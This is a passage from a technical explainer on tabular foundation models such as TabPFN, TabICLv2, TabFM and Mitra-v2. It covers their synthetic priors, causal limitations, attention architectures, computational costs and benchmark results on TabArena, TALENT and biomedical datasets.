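Rows are exchangeable if shuffling them doesn't change the probability of the table. *TabOmics* (2026), which describes a model for biological tables trained on the TabICLv2 prior, explains that the generated rows are exchangeable because the generator draws the root inputs independently for each row and applies the same graph and functions to all of them.

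Exchangeable rows don't have to be independent. For some tables, TabPFN v2's program draws a set of prototypes and builds each row's root values as a weighted mixture of them. The resulting rows can resemble one another, like patients from a few large families, but their order still carries no information. Order does matter if, for example, a hospital replaces its blood-pressure monitors halfway through a study and the table has no date column. TabPFN-3's temporal prior drops the exchangeability assumption for some tables by letting variables depend on earlier points in time.

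The assumption of a single process is stricter in practice, because people often want predictions for a new year, hospital or country, where the process may differ. Kobialka and colleagues formally assume that, given the process, the context rows and the query row are independent draws from the same distribution. Besides the TabPFN releases in the table, TAFFY relaxes this assumption by using mixed contexts.

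The 2022 TabPFN paper justifies the preference for simple graphs by Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two adequate explanations is preferable, and equates simplicity with few variables and few parameters. The program draws the average number of neurons per layer from a range of 5 to 130 on a logarithmic scale, so an average between 5 and 10 is as likely as one between 65 and 130. With few context rows, TabPFN's predictions follow these simple explanations closely, and with more rows it fits more complicated functions. This is probably sensible for small medical datasets, but it could make predictions less accurate if the true relationship is complicated and the data are scarce.

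Graphs without cycles also cannot represent feedback, such as pain causing poor sleep that worsens the pain, unless they have separate variables for successive times. TabPFN-3's temporal prior includes such variables.

Assuming normal noise restricts the synthetic data less than it seems to, because the functions can turn that noise into skewed values. The generator is more restrictive about missing values. TabPFN v2's program deletes each value with the same probability, whatever the value is. In a clinic, a blood test is often missing because the doctor saw no reason to order it, so its absence provides information about the patient. A network trained on random gaps has not learned to use this information.

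Limits on table size are easier to exceed than the others. TabPFN v2's developers recommend it for tables with up to about five times as many rows and three times as many features as its largest training tables. The training tables for TabICL and TabICLv2 had up to 60,000 rows and 100 features. Some models have a stricter limit on the number of classes. For example, TabPFN v2 can't natively output more than 10.

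Some of the prior's assumptions come from filtering the generated tables. TabICLv2's program fits a simple tree model to each new table and discards the table if the model does no better than a constant guess. In the first stage of training, this and a related check on the graph removed about 35% of the classification tables and 25% of the regression tables. The filter speeds up training, but it also makes the label nearly always predictable to some degree. A table whose columns are unrelated to the label is therefore outside this prior, and the network might well treat noise in it as a pattern. Kumo Tabular no longer rejects tables because of their graph, but it still rejects those whose label a model can't predict.

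Other assumptions in the prior are unintentional. TabPFN v1 did worst, relative to other methods, on the *collins* dataset, where it scored about 98% while most of the others were close to 100%. The cause was a large number of irrelevant features. With only the five most important features, TabPFN also reached 100%. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues suggested adding more irrelevant features to the prior, and version 2 includes them as unconnected graphs.

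Real data can influence a synthetic prior even if the network never trains on them. The TabPFN team chose the settings for version 1 partly by looking at 150 real datasets, including their class balance and the correlations between their features. For version 2, it ran random searches and kept the settings that did best on a set of real development tables. The TabICLv2 team, however, worked mostly from general principles, because testing each ingredient would have taken too much computation and might have tailored the prior to the test tables.

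Users can't check all of these assumptions for the newest commercial models. The code for the TabICLv2 prior is public, and TabOmics was trained on tables from the released package. *TabPFN-3*, however, describes its eight changes in a sentence or two each, without formulas or probabilities. *TabPFN-3.5* describes its prior in a single paragraph, as producing more realistic tables with many categories, many features or separate groups. Users have to infer from the model's behaviour how often TabPFN-3.5's training tables were shifted, and in what way.

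### Why causal training tables don't give causal predictions

Although the standard models train on data from millions of causal models, they can't predict what would happen if somebody changed one of the variables, because their training doesn't include that task. In the example with four variables, class 1 is more likely when feature A is high, since both depend on the hidden Z1. If somebody set feature A to a high value by hand, the label would not change, because no arrow leads from A to the label. The network would still predict class 1, which is the right answer for its training task, because every training row came from a process that nobody had interfered with.

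It is also easy to mistake a predictor for a cause in real data. Patients who take heart medication are more likely to have heart disease than patients who don't, so a medication column would help the clinic's predictions, but stopping the medication would not prevent heart disease.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues made this distinction in the 2022 paper using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation", whose first rung is association and whose second is predicting the effects of interventions. They place TabPFN on "rung 1.5" because it predicts from associations but assumes that a causal model produced the data.

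Inferring the graph from the table first would not solve the problem, because different graphs can produce identical data. Suppose that A and Y both have mean 0 and variance 1. In one model, A causes Y:

Y = 0.8 × A + noise with variance 0.36

In the other model, Y causes A:

A = 0.8 × Y + noise with variance 0.36

If the noise and the causes are normally distributed, the model where A causes Y and the model where Y causes A give the same joint distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. Both predict an average Y of 1.6 for rows where A is observed to be 2. If somebody sets A to 2, the average is still 1.6 in the first model but 0 in the second. You cannot tell which model produced the rows, however many you have. This is harmless for ordinary prediction, but it matters a great deal for a decision about treatment.

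TabPFN can also generate new rows, but experiments show that its lack of causal knowledge can introduce errors. It generates one column at a time, using the columns before it. Tugnoli, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, tested it on a four-variable causal model in which two unrelated causes share an effect. When the effect came before its causes in the column order, the generated data showed a correlation between the causes that didn't exist in the original. Perfect predictions at each step would have avoided this, so the false correlation comes from small errors that add up. Generating the columns in causal order reduces their effect. Using the true causal graph to generate each variable only from its direct causes improved the data in most settings, but using a graph inferred from the data brought no consistent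 benefit.

Two models from 2025, Do-PFN (Jake Robertson and colleagues) and CausalPFN (Vahid Balazadeh and colleagues), change the training target instead. As Tugnoli and colleagues describe them, both take observational data, a patient's characteristics, and a treatment as input. Do-PFN predicts the distribution of the outcome under an intervention. CausalPFN estimates the expected potential outcomes, the average results that such patients would have with and without the treatment. The difference between these averages is the effect of the treatment.

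Simulated data make it possible to train a network to predict the effects of interventions, because the program that generated a table can rerun the process with one variable fixed. The program removes the arrows leading into that variable in the causal graph, sets its value and recomputes everything that depends on it. The context rows still come from the original process, but the network must predict the outcome of the altered one. As in ordinary prediction, a network that achieved the lowest expected loss would output the posterior distribution of the outcome under the intervention, averaged over all causal models that fit the context.

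This average depends on the prior even with unlimited data. If a prior contained only the two models of A and Y and gave them equal probability, the ideal prediction for Y after setting A to 2 would average 0.8, halfway between 1.6 and 0. This would be true with a hundred context rows or a million. A prior in which treatments always come before outcomes would give 1.6. Anyone who uses such a model to choose a treatment therefore needs reasons from outside the table, such as the order of events or a randomised trial, to believe the causal assumptions behind its training data.

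## How the network reads a table and makes a prediction

Two networks trained on the same prior have the same ideal output, but one may approximate it more closely or need far less computation. These differences depend largely on the architecture, the fixed sequence of operations that turns the table into a prediction. TabPFN v1 compares whole rows, and versions 2 to 2.6 compare cells or small groups of cells. TabPFN-3 adopted the TabICL design, which summarises each column, compresses each row into one vector and then compares the rows.

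### How attention works

The network stores what it has computed about an item, such as a patient, in a vector (a list of numbers, often a few hundred). An attention layer multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives three new vectors called the query, the key and the value. (Every row has an attention query, including the context rows, so the term has nothing to do with query rows.) To update item i, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every item j. It then converts these scores into weights that add up to 1:

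wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys. The layer averages the values with these weights and adds the result to item i's vector.

Suppose that, after the division by √d, the clinic's new patient has scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three diagnosed patients. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of the update comes from the first patient. A layer runs several of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. One head might match patients by age and another by blood pressure.

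In all three designs, the context rows attend to one another, but the query rows attend only to the context rows. The prediction for one patient therefore doesn't depend on which other patients are in the query rows.

### Comparing whole rows

TabPFN v1 turns each row into a single vector by multiplying the features by learned weights and adding them up. For context rows, it also adds a vector for the label. Attention then runs over the rows, computing about n² scores per head and layer for n context rows, regardless of the number of features.

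This takes little computation, but the network has to mix a patient's measurements before comparing any patients. The mixing weights also depend on column position, so cholesterol gets different weights in the third column than in the fifth.

### Comparing cells

TabPFN v2 keeps a separate vector for every cell or pair of cells. Each of its 12 layers has two attention steps. In the first, a cell draws on the other cells in its row, so the vector for a patient's blood pressure can take in the patient's age. In the second, it draws on the other cells in its column, so the same vector can take in other patients' blood pressure. A small neural network then processes each vector separately. The label is an extra column, which is blank for the new patient, and the network predicts the label from that blank cell's vector.

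Mitra also alternates between rows and columns, according to the review *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a deeper version of the design, with 18 layers for regression and 24 for classification. The model puts three features into each vector instead of two, which reduces the number of vectors. It also adds 64 artificial "thinking" rows, which are learned during pretraining and are the same for every table. These rows allow extra computation, and other rows can attend to them when no real row is relevant.

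This design needs a lot of compute because attention runs separately in every column and every row. A table with n rows and m features has n² attention scores in each column and m² in each row, for a total of n²m + nm². *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* gives the computational complexity of version 2 as n² + m², which counts only one column and one row. The TabICLv2 paper by Qu and colleagues gives the longer formula, and Prior Labs uses it for TabPFN-2.5, with m capped at 500, the most features a single pass can handle.

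### Compressing rows before comparing them

The TabICL design avoids most of this cost by working in three stages:

1. **Columns.** The network processes each column on its own. A set of 128 learned vectors first attends to the context rows' cells, which produces a summary of the column. Every cell in the column then attends to the summary rather than to all the other cells, so the cost grows in proportion to n instead of n².
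2. **Rows.** Within each row, four additional vectors attend to the cells and collect information from them. The network joins these four vectors, of 128 numbers each, into one vector of 512 numbers and discards the cells.
3. **Comparison.** Attention runs over the row vectors, much as in TabPFN v1. TabICLv2 has 12 layers for this stage and TabPFN-3 has 24.

The column summaries capture the shape of each column's distribution. The TabICL paper plots the summaries of 40,000 synthetic columns, and those with similar skew lie close together, as do those with similarly heavy tails.

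The original TabICL adds the labels only in the third stage, so they can't influence how it compresses each row. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 add a vector for the label to every cell of the context rows at the start, so the column stage can detect that cholesterol tends to be higher in patients with heart disease. Qu and colleagues removed one component of TabICLv2 at a time and found that adding the labels early was among the most useful changes to the architecture. The gain was equivalent to winning about 64% of comparisons against the model without early labels.

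### What each design costs

The table lists the number of attention scores per head in one layer, calculated from the formulas. TabPFN v1 and v2 were not designed for the largest dataset, so their figures for it are only for comparison.

| Table (rows × features) | Whole rows: n² | Cells: n²m + nm² | Compressed rows: n² + nm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 4 | 90,000 | 364,800 | 94,800 |
| 10,000 × 100 | 100 million | 10.1 billion | 200 million |
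| 1,000,000 × 200 | 1 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.04 trillion |

The choice between comparing cells and comparing compressed rows hardly matters for the clinic's 300 patients, but with a million rows, comparing cells takes almost 200 times as many scores.

The formulas leave out the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the grouping of features and the column stage of TabICL, so real differences in speed are smaller. With 10,000 rows and 100 features, the formulas differ by a factor of 50, but *TabICL* reports about 20 seconds for its own model and 100 seconds for TabPFN v2. The gap widens on larger tables, and TabICLv2 was 10.6 times as fast as TabPFN-2.5 with 50,000 rows and 100 features.

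Long tables also make attention less selective. Suppose the one context row that matters scores 8 higher than every other row. Among 1,000 other rows it gets 75% of the weight, but among a million it gets only 0.3%, because the small weights of the other rows add up. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3 counteract this by multiplying the attention queries by a learned factor that depends on the logarithm of the number of context rows. If the factor doubled between a thousand rows and a million, as the logarithm does, the lead would grow from 8 to 16 and the row would get 90% of the weight among a million others.

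Qu and colleagues tested this with an artificial problem in which one relevant context row was hidden among up to 15,000 irrelevant ones. The network with their version of the scaling classified all 20 test points near that row correctly, while a network without scaling failed to pick out the relevant row.

### From a cell to a vector

Attention only works on vectors, so the program first converts each cell into a vector. TabPFN v2 replaces categories with whole numbers, standardises each column (subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation) and multiplies the result by learned weights. This simple encoding causes several problems, which the developers have dealt with one by one.

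A network that identifies columns only by their distributions can't distinguish columns that have the same distribution. In a classic dataset about a balance scale, the four features are the weight and distance on each side, and each takes the same five values equally often. Such a network can't tell left from right, so it gives a scale that tips to the left the same vector as its mirror image. *TabICL* shows this happening for many rows of the dataset.

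TabPFN v2 tells columns apart by adding a random vector to all cells of a column. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) points out that earlier networks had to learn such vectors separately for every dataset, which made those networks hard to transfer to new tables. TabICL instead uses codes that depend on a column's position in the table.

TabICLv2 also groups the features. Group j contains columns j, j + 1 and j + 3, wrapping back to the first column after the last. With seven columns, the groups are (1, 2, 4), (2, 3, 5), (3, 4, 6) and so on up to (7, 1, 3). Each column belongs to three groups, and if the table has at least seven columns, no two of them share more than one group. There are as many groups as columns, so grouping doesn't shrink the table as it does in TabPFN v2. TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 use the same scheme.

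**Missing values.** TabICLv2 replaces a missing value with the column's mean, so a patient without a cholesterol test looks like a patient with average cholesterol. The TabPFN models from version 2 on add a separate input that is 1 if the value is missing and 0 otherwise. This input allows a network to use the absence of a test as information about the patient, but version 2 has not learned to do this because it was trained only on data with randomly placed gaps.

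Suppose a column contains postcodes numbered from 1 to 5,000. After standardisation, neighbouring codes differ by only about 0.0007, so multiplying them by ordinary weights produces almost identical vectors. TabPFN-3.5 therefore adds Fourier features, an idea the *TabPFN-3.5* paper credits to Google's TabFM. The model multiplies each value by 32 learned frequencies and takes the sine and cosine of the results. At a frequency of 1,000, neighbouring postcodes would be about 0.7 radians apart, enough to move the sine from 0 to 0.64.

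**Skewed columns.** Five people might have incomes of 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 10 million. Standardisation turns the first four into numbers between −0.504 and −0.496 and the last into 2.0, which nearly erases the differences among the first four. TabPFN-3.5 also encodes each value's rank among the context rows, using the empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF). The ranks are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Taking the logarithm of income, or applying any other transformation that preserves the order, would not change them. The standardised values remain in the input, so the network can still use the large gap between the highest income and the others.

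Earlier TabPFN versions handled skewed columns by transforming the table in several ways before passing it to the network. TabPFN-3.5 no longer does this.

### From similar patients to a probability

Up to TabPFN-2.6, a small neural network converts the final vector of a query row into class probabilities. It has a fixed number of outputs, one per class, so it can't handle more classes than its developers planned for (10 in version 2). TabPFN-3 instead averages the labels of the context rows, weighted by their similarity to the query row. The probability of class c is

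p(c) = (1/H) Σₕ Σₙ αₙ⁽ʰ⁾ · [yₙ = c]

where H is the number of heads and [yₙ = c] is 1 if context row n belongs to class c and 0 if it doesn't. The weight αₙ⁽ʰ⁾ comes from the attention formula, with a query computed from the query row's final vector and keys computed from those of the context rows. If the three diagnosed patients have average weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and only the first has heart disease, the new patient's probability is 0.67.

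This resembles the old method of predicting from a patient's nearest neighbours, but the network measures similarity between vectors that have already passed through all its layers. Two patients with quite different measurements can have similar vectors if the differences are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Because of the formula, a class with no context rows always gets a probability of practically zero.

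The formula works for any number of classes, but TabPFN-3 handles at most 160 because the network adds label vectors to the context rows and has learned only 160 of them. For regression, TabPFN-3 still predicts probabilities for bins.

TabICLv2 was trained with at most 10 classes, so it splits larger problems into smaller ones. With 16 classes, for example, it writes each class number as two digits from 0 to 3. It runs the column stage twice, using one of the two digits as the label each time, and averages the results. The final stage sorts the classes into groups and chooses a group and then a class within it.

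TabPFN-3's decoder, which produces the prediction, accepts the row vectors from any layer, so researchers can check what the network would have predicted if it had stopped early. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Does Depth Help?* for all 24 layers of the comparison stage on 272 classification datasets. By the tenth layer, 72% of the predictions had settled on their final class. Because the decoder is adapted to the last layer, they also fitted a separate decoder for each layer on 72 of the datasets. With these decoders, accuracy rose from 82.2% after the third layer to 85.6% after the last.

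The later layers helped most with query rows in regions where the classes overlap, such as a borderline patient. A much shallower network could probably handle the clear cases. The layers are not interchangeable. Gong and colleagues found that running one layer repeatedly in place of the others, or changing their order, made predictions worse on average.

### Why the network reads the table several times

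Moving the cholesterol column to the front of the clinic's table shouldn't change the prediction. If the generator shuffles the columns of its tables, as TabICL's does, the exact Bayesian answer doesn't depend on column order, so any effect of order on the network's output is approximation error.

Some of these symmetries are exact. Attention over rows uses no row positions, so the order of the patients does not change the prediction. Standardisation removes the units, so cholesterol gives the same prediction in milligrams per decilitre as in millimoles per litre.

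The order of the columns can also affect the prediction. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* describes TabPFN v2 as invariant to feature order in its main text, but its methods section says that the models are "not fully permutation invariant". Attention between cells would be invariant by itself, but the random name tags and the pairing of neighbouring columns break the symmetry. In later models, position codes and groups of three columns break it. The numbering of the classes can matter too, because the network uses a different learned vector for each class number.

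Developers restore these symmetries approximately by running the network on several copies of the table, each with its columns and often its classes in a different order, and averaging the predictions. Restoring them exactly would require running every possible order, which for ten columns means about 3.6 million passes. TabPFN-3.5 uses eight by default, so moving a column can still change a probability slightly.

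Averaging also tends to improve the predictions. If two copies assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the true class, their log losses are 0.51 and 0.22, which average 0.367. The averaged probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the loss of the average can never exceed the average loss, and the benefit grows as the copies disagree more.

The copies can also contain different features. By default, each pass of TabPFN-3 uses at most 200 features. If a table has more, the program rotates through them so that every feature appears in at least one copy. For tables with more than 100,000 rows, it fits a small tree model to a sample of the rows and keeps the features most useful to that model.

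### Saving time and memory

Because context rows never attend to query rows, the computation for the 300 diagnosed patients is the same for every new patient. The program can cache their keys and values and reuse them. For TabPFN v2 with 10,000 rows and 10 features, this reduced prediction time on a CPU from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds. But the cache had to hold keys and values for every cell, which took too much memory for large tables. TabPFN-3 stores mainly one key and one value per row and layer, with 64 numbers each. At two bytes per number, 24 layers and a million rows need about 6 GB. The vectors for the decoder add another 1 GB, which brings the total to the 7 GB that *TabPFN-3* reports for each copy of the table.

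Before compression, TabPFN-3 computes a vector for every cell. For a million rows and 200 features, these vectors would take about 51 GB, so the program processes the table in chunks. It first computes the column summaries from all context rows, a few columns at a time. Then it runs the rows through the first two stages in batches, using the stored summaries, and keeps only the compressed row vectors. Chunking doesn't change the result, because at this point each row's computation depends on other rows only through the summaries. For the largest tables, it reduces peak memory about fivefold.

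### What compression can lose

TabPFN-3 compresses each row into 512 numbers, whether the table has four features or 2,000, and the layers that then compare rows can't access the individual cells. *TabPFN-3* acknowledges that this early compression can become a bottleneck when a table has very many rows and features. A network that compares cells avoids this problem because each layer can still access the individual features after comparing rows.

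Interactions between features are probably the information most easily lost in compression. Suppose half of the patients carry a gene variant, and a coin toss decides whether each patient gets drug A or drug B. Carriers have a 10% risk of heart disease on drug A and a 30% risk on drug B, and for everyone else the two risks are reversed. The average risk is then 20% for either drug, and also 20% with or without the variant. Neither the drug column nor the gene column is related to the diagnosis on its own, so the column stage gives no indication that they matter unless they happen to share a group. The row stage then compresses each patient's data into a vector without comparing patients. With a dozen features, the vector likely has room for both columns, but with thousands it may not. The loss matters more in a long table, which contains enough evidence to detect such an interaction if the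 details survive.

There is little direct evidence for the bottleneck. Prior Labs compared its models on six biomedical datasets with at least 1,100 features but only 100 to 320 rows. With the same number of passes, a version of TabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned on real data could slightly outperform TabPFN-3. The company suggests that the older model may use the features better because it compares cells, but it also reads 500 features per pass to TabPFN-3's 200, which could equally explain the gap. With 32 passes, TabPFN-3 had the best score. *TabICL* found no weakness on benchmark tables with many features, even though its model compresses rows before it has any labels. However, none of those tables had more than about 150,000 rows.

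TabPFN-3.5 keeps the design but collects information from each row with eight vectors instead of four, which lengthens the row's combined vector to 1,024 numbers. This roughly quadruples the number of parameters but only doubles the running time on long tables.

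## How accurate the models are on real tables

Developers test these models on real tables to find out whether the models' priors are realistic enough. Most report results on two public dataset collections, TabArena and TALENT.

### How TabArena works

For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks by hand and kept 51. They dropped duplicates, tables derived from images, data generated by a formula, and datasets not published for a real prediction task. They also required at least 500 training rows, so the clinic's 300 patients would have been too few. Of the 51 datasets, 38 are for classification and 13 for regression.

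TabArena also includes only datasets that suit a random split into training and test rows, so it tests models under the conditions that most of their priors assume. It excludes predictions for a later year or a new hospital, which a newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes.

For each dataset, a model predicts each third of the rows from the other two thirds. The procedure runs ten times for datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows and three times for larger ones, for a total of 816 splits. The score is the area under the ROC curve for two classes, the log loss for more than two, and the root mean squared error for regression.

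The benchmark tests conventional models fairly. It runs gradient-boosted trees and ordinary neural networks with their default settings, with the best of about 200 random settings ("tuned"), and as a weighted combination of models with different settings ("tuned and ensembled"). Each setting can take up to an hour per split. The benchmark also includes AutoGluon, an automated system that trains and combines many kinds of model, usually with a four-hour limit.

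TabArena summarises the results as Elo ratings, which come from chess. On each split, the model with the lower error beats the other. The ratings are chosen so that a model with a lead of d points has an expected win rate of

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a model rated 400 points above another is expected to beat it 91% of the time, and a model rated 84 points above, 62% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a fixed rating of 1,000.

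These win rates are approximate, because one number per model can't describe every pairing. In September 2026, the strongest TabPFN variant was 87 points ahead of TabFM+, an enhanced version of Google's model, and 124 points ahead of the best AutoGluon ensemble. The formula predicts win rates of 62% and 67%, but *TabPFN-3.5* reports 57% and 79%.

Elo also doesn't measure the size of a win. TabArena therefore reports "improvability", the average share of a model's error that would be removed by switching to the best model for each dataset. If a model's error on a dataset is 0.10 and the best model's is 0.09, its improvability on that dataset is 10%.

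### What TALENT adds

TALENT is larger and less selective. According to *Xiaomi-TabLDM*, it has 300 datasets, with 120 for binary classification, 80 for multiclass classification and 100 for regression. Erickson and colleagues found that only 39 of the 300 met their criteria. Each dataset has one fixed split, with 64% of the rows for training, 16% for validation (choosing settings) and 20% for testing. With so many datasets, a few unusual ones affect the ranking less, but using a single split makes the result on each dataset noisier.

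A tabular foundation model with fixed weights has little use for the fixed split's validation rows except as extra context. Tao and colleagues scored the models with and without them on 274 datasets. Adding the rows raised EXAONE Tabular by 67 Elo points, TabFM by 25 and Mitra-v2 by 11. EXAONE was below Mitra-v2 without the rows and above it with them, so a detail of the protocol can decide the order of models this close together.

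### From the *Nature* result to the current leaders

Hollmann and colleagues' *Nature* paper of January 2025 made these models widely known. Its main result was that, on classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN v2 performed better in 2.8 seconds than conventional models did after four hours of tuning.

TabArena's first results, published that June, supported the claim for small tables, but TabPFN v2 couldn't run on the benchmark's larger datasets. Across the whole benchmark, tuned boosted trees were still strong, and the best neural networks matched or beat them after tuning and ensembling.

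By September 2026, only tabular foundation models and automated systems like AutoGluon remained in TabArena's top ten. The figures below come from *TabPFN-3.5*, and lower improvability is better.

| Method | Elo | 95% interval | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 1828–2045 | 4.8% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1801–1953 | 7.0% |
| TabFM+ | 1823 | 1742–1927 | 5.8% |
| AutoGluon 1.6, noncommercial | 1786 | 1729–1883 | 8.2% |
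| TabFM | 1780 | 1685–1879 | 6.1% |
| EXAONE Tabular | 1747 | 1693–1817 | 9.0% |
| AutoGluon 1.6, extreme | 1737 | 1686–1823 | 8.8% |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1583–1697 | 11.0% |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 1511–1629 | 11.8% |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 1433–1517 | 14.3% |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 1376–1432 | 16.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 1361–1427 | 16.1% |

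The lead over boosted trees is the clearest result. TabPFN-3.5 is 462 points ahead of LightGBM, the best tree-based entry. That lead corresponds to a win rate of about 93%, and the two models' intervals are far apart.

The order among the leaders is much less certain. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 leads TabFM by 84 points and the "extreme" version of AutoGluon 1.6 by 130, which correspond to expected win rates of 62% and 68%. Its lead over the stronger, noncommercial version of AutoGluon is only 80 points. Both AutoGluon versions contain tabular foundation models, so these results don't show a lead over conventional methods.

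TabPFN-3.5's advantage also depends on the size of the table. On the 36 datasets with up to 10,000 training rows, it leads TabFM by 43 points, which means it wins about 56% of the time. On the 15 larger datasets, it leads by 307 points and wins about 85% of the time. TabFM's training tables had at most 16,384 rows, which probably explains part of the difference. For a table as small as the clinic's, there is little reason to expect either model to be more accurate.

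TabFM is slightly ahead on improvability. Prior Labs attributes the remaining gap between TabPFN-3.5 and Google's models mainly to two datasets on which the area under the curve already exceeds 0.997. On such datasets, a tiny absolute difference can be a large share of the remaining error. This explanation is reasonable, but a bank screening for rare fraud might care about such a difference.

TabPFN-3.5 has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about a tenth as long as TabFM and a fifth as long as AutoGluon. Tuned CatBoost takes over 20 minutes to fit per 1,000 training rows, compared with about two seconds for TabPFN-3.5. CatBoost is then faster at prediction, taking 0.04 seconds for 1,000 new rows, compared with 0.44 seconds for TabPFN-3.5. Prior Labs re-timed the foundation models after removing overhead from the benchmark's software but kept the original timings for the tree models, so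 the comparison between the two groups is rough.

### Three claims to first place

Three companies have announced a first place on TabArena since the summer. They were mostly comparing their models with different rivals:

| Model | Claim | Elo in its own report | Use on each new table | Missing from the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabFM | First among default foundation models | 1785 | Fixed weights | TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 |
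| Mitra-v2 | First among single models | 1775 | Fine-tunes eight copies | TabPFN-3.5 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | First on the benchmark | 1866 | Fixed weights, eight passes | Mitra-v2, Kumo Tabular |

Amazon's claim is the most recent. On 10 November, Kong (2026) stated in *Mitra-v2* that the model leads all other single models. This probably refers to a comparison that Tao and colleagues published in September, in which Mitra-v2 was one point ahead of TabFM and 137 ahead of TabPFN-3. Tao and colleagues call the result a statistical tie with TabFM and EXAONE. The comparison did not include TabPFN-3.5, which was released in mid-September.

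Elo ratings depend on which models take part, so comparing numbers from different reports is risky. Here, though, the two pools overlap heavily, and the models they share have similar ratings. LightGBM has 1,404 points in both, and TabFM has 1,774 in Amazon's and 1,780 in Prior Labs'. A rating of 1,775 would put Mitra-v2 level with TabFM and about 90 points behind TabPFN-3.5. On the published evidence, TabPFN-3.5 is the strongest single model on TabArena, though Kumo Tabular has yet to be placed in the same comparison.

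The models' "default" settings also differ in whether they change the weights. Mitra-v2's default fine-tunes each of eight copies for 50 steps, which typically takes about nine minutes per split, while TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM leave their weights unchanged. The rating of 1,775 applies only to Mitra-v2 with this fine-tuning, according to *mitra-finetune*, Amazon's software package for the procedure. Tao and colleagues report no result for Mitra-v2 without fine-tuning.

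Settings at prediction time can matter as much as the choice of model. When Tao and colleagues raised the maximum number of context rows from 8,192 to 32,768 without changing the pretrained weights, Mitra-v2's regression rating rose by 88 points, which is about the size of TabPFN-3.5's lead over TabFM on the full benchmark.

Google has a stronger system, TabFM-Auto, that is missing from Prior Labs' table. The language model Gemini writes a program to prepare each dataset for TabFM, then tests the program on the training rows and revises it, for up to 96 attempts or six hours. For data on aircraft wings, the program calculated the Reynolds number, a standard quantity in fluid dynamics. *TabFM* reports that this approach gained 172 Elo points on classification and 337 on regression, and reduced the error on 41 of the 51 datasets. These gains exceed TabPFN-3.5-Thinking's lead over TabFM, so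 TabFM-Auto may well be the most accurate system on the benchmark. But Gemini learned from public text, which may include discussions of these well-known datasets.

TALENT doesn't establish the order of the leading models either, because neither comparison on it includes all of them. *TabPFN-3.5* reports an average rank of 2.95 for the new model on 274 datasets, against 4.48 for TabPFN-3 and 5.35 for TabICLv2, but leaves out TabFM, EXAONE and Mitra-v2. Tao and colleagues include those three, which finish close together and well ahead of TabPFN-3, but leave out TabPFN-3.5. In both comparisons, the foundation models are far ahead of the conventional ones. In Amazon's, the weakest of the five foundation models is more than 225 Elo points ahead of the best conventional model.

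### Tests in medicine, chemistry and finance

General benchmarks contain few tables with thousands of columns, which are common in biology. *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) collects 94 public biomedical datasets, including health records, gene activity, proteins and drug discovery. The widest has almost 40,000 features. The study tested 23 models and allowed up to 100 settings and six hours of tuning per dataset, or two hours per fold for small datasets.

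They also adapted the splits to the data. Where a dataset had several rows from the same patient, for instance, they could keep those rows on one side of the split. For some molecular datasets, they did the same with molecules that share a scaffold, or core structure. Otherwise, a model could score well on a new molecule because it had seen a near-copy. Splitting by scaffold makes the test harder and closer to drug discovery, where chemists want predictions for unfamiliar compounds.

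The main comparison covers the 21 models that can handle every type of task:

| Model | Type | Average rank (of 21) | Seconds to predict 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 8.0 | 24 |
| RealTabPFN-2.5 | Foundation model | 8.0 | 76 |
| TabM | Neural network | 8.2 | 0.4 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | Foundation model | 8.2 | 71 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 9.1 | 0.05 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 10.0 | 0.02 |
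| Ridge regression | Linear | 11.2 | 0.003 |

The winner's average rank was only 8 out of 21, which means that the best model varied a lot from dataset to dataset. No two of the top ten models, which include CatBoost and LightGBM, differed by a statistically significant amount. The test corrects for comparing many pairs, so it could easily have missed small differences, but it should have detected a lead as large as the one on TabArena.

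Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also report that at least one foundation model was among the top five on 88 of the 94 datasets, compared with 57 for tree-based models. This result is less decisive than it sounds because five of the 21 models were foundation models. Random rankings would have put at least one of them in the top five on about 74 datasets.

Several things could explain why these results differ from TabArena's. The study used TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2, which TabPFN-3.5 now beats by a wide margin on general tables. Some of its datasets also exceed the models' size limits, and 36 have more than the 2,000 features TabPFN-2.5 was designed for. TabPFN-2.5 produced no result on 11 of the 94 datasets, with timeouts and memory limits among the common causes. Linear models did relatively better on tables with many features and few rows. It is unclear whether the newest models do better on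 this kind of data, so a high rank on TabArena may not carry over to a hospital's wide tables.

Principal component analysis, which replaces the columns with a smaller number of weighted combinations of them, improved TabICLv2's results on 26 of the 36 widest datasets and let it run on one more. It improved TabPFN-2.5's results on only 8 of 30, perhaps because that model's software already includes a similar step.

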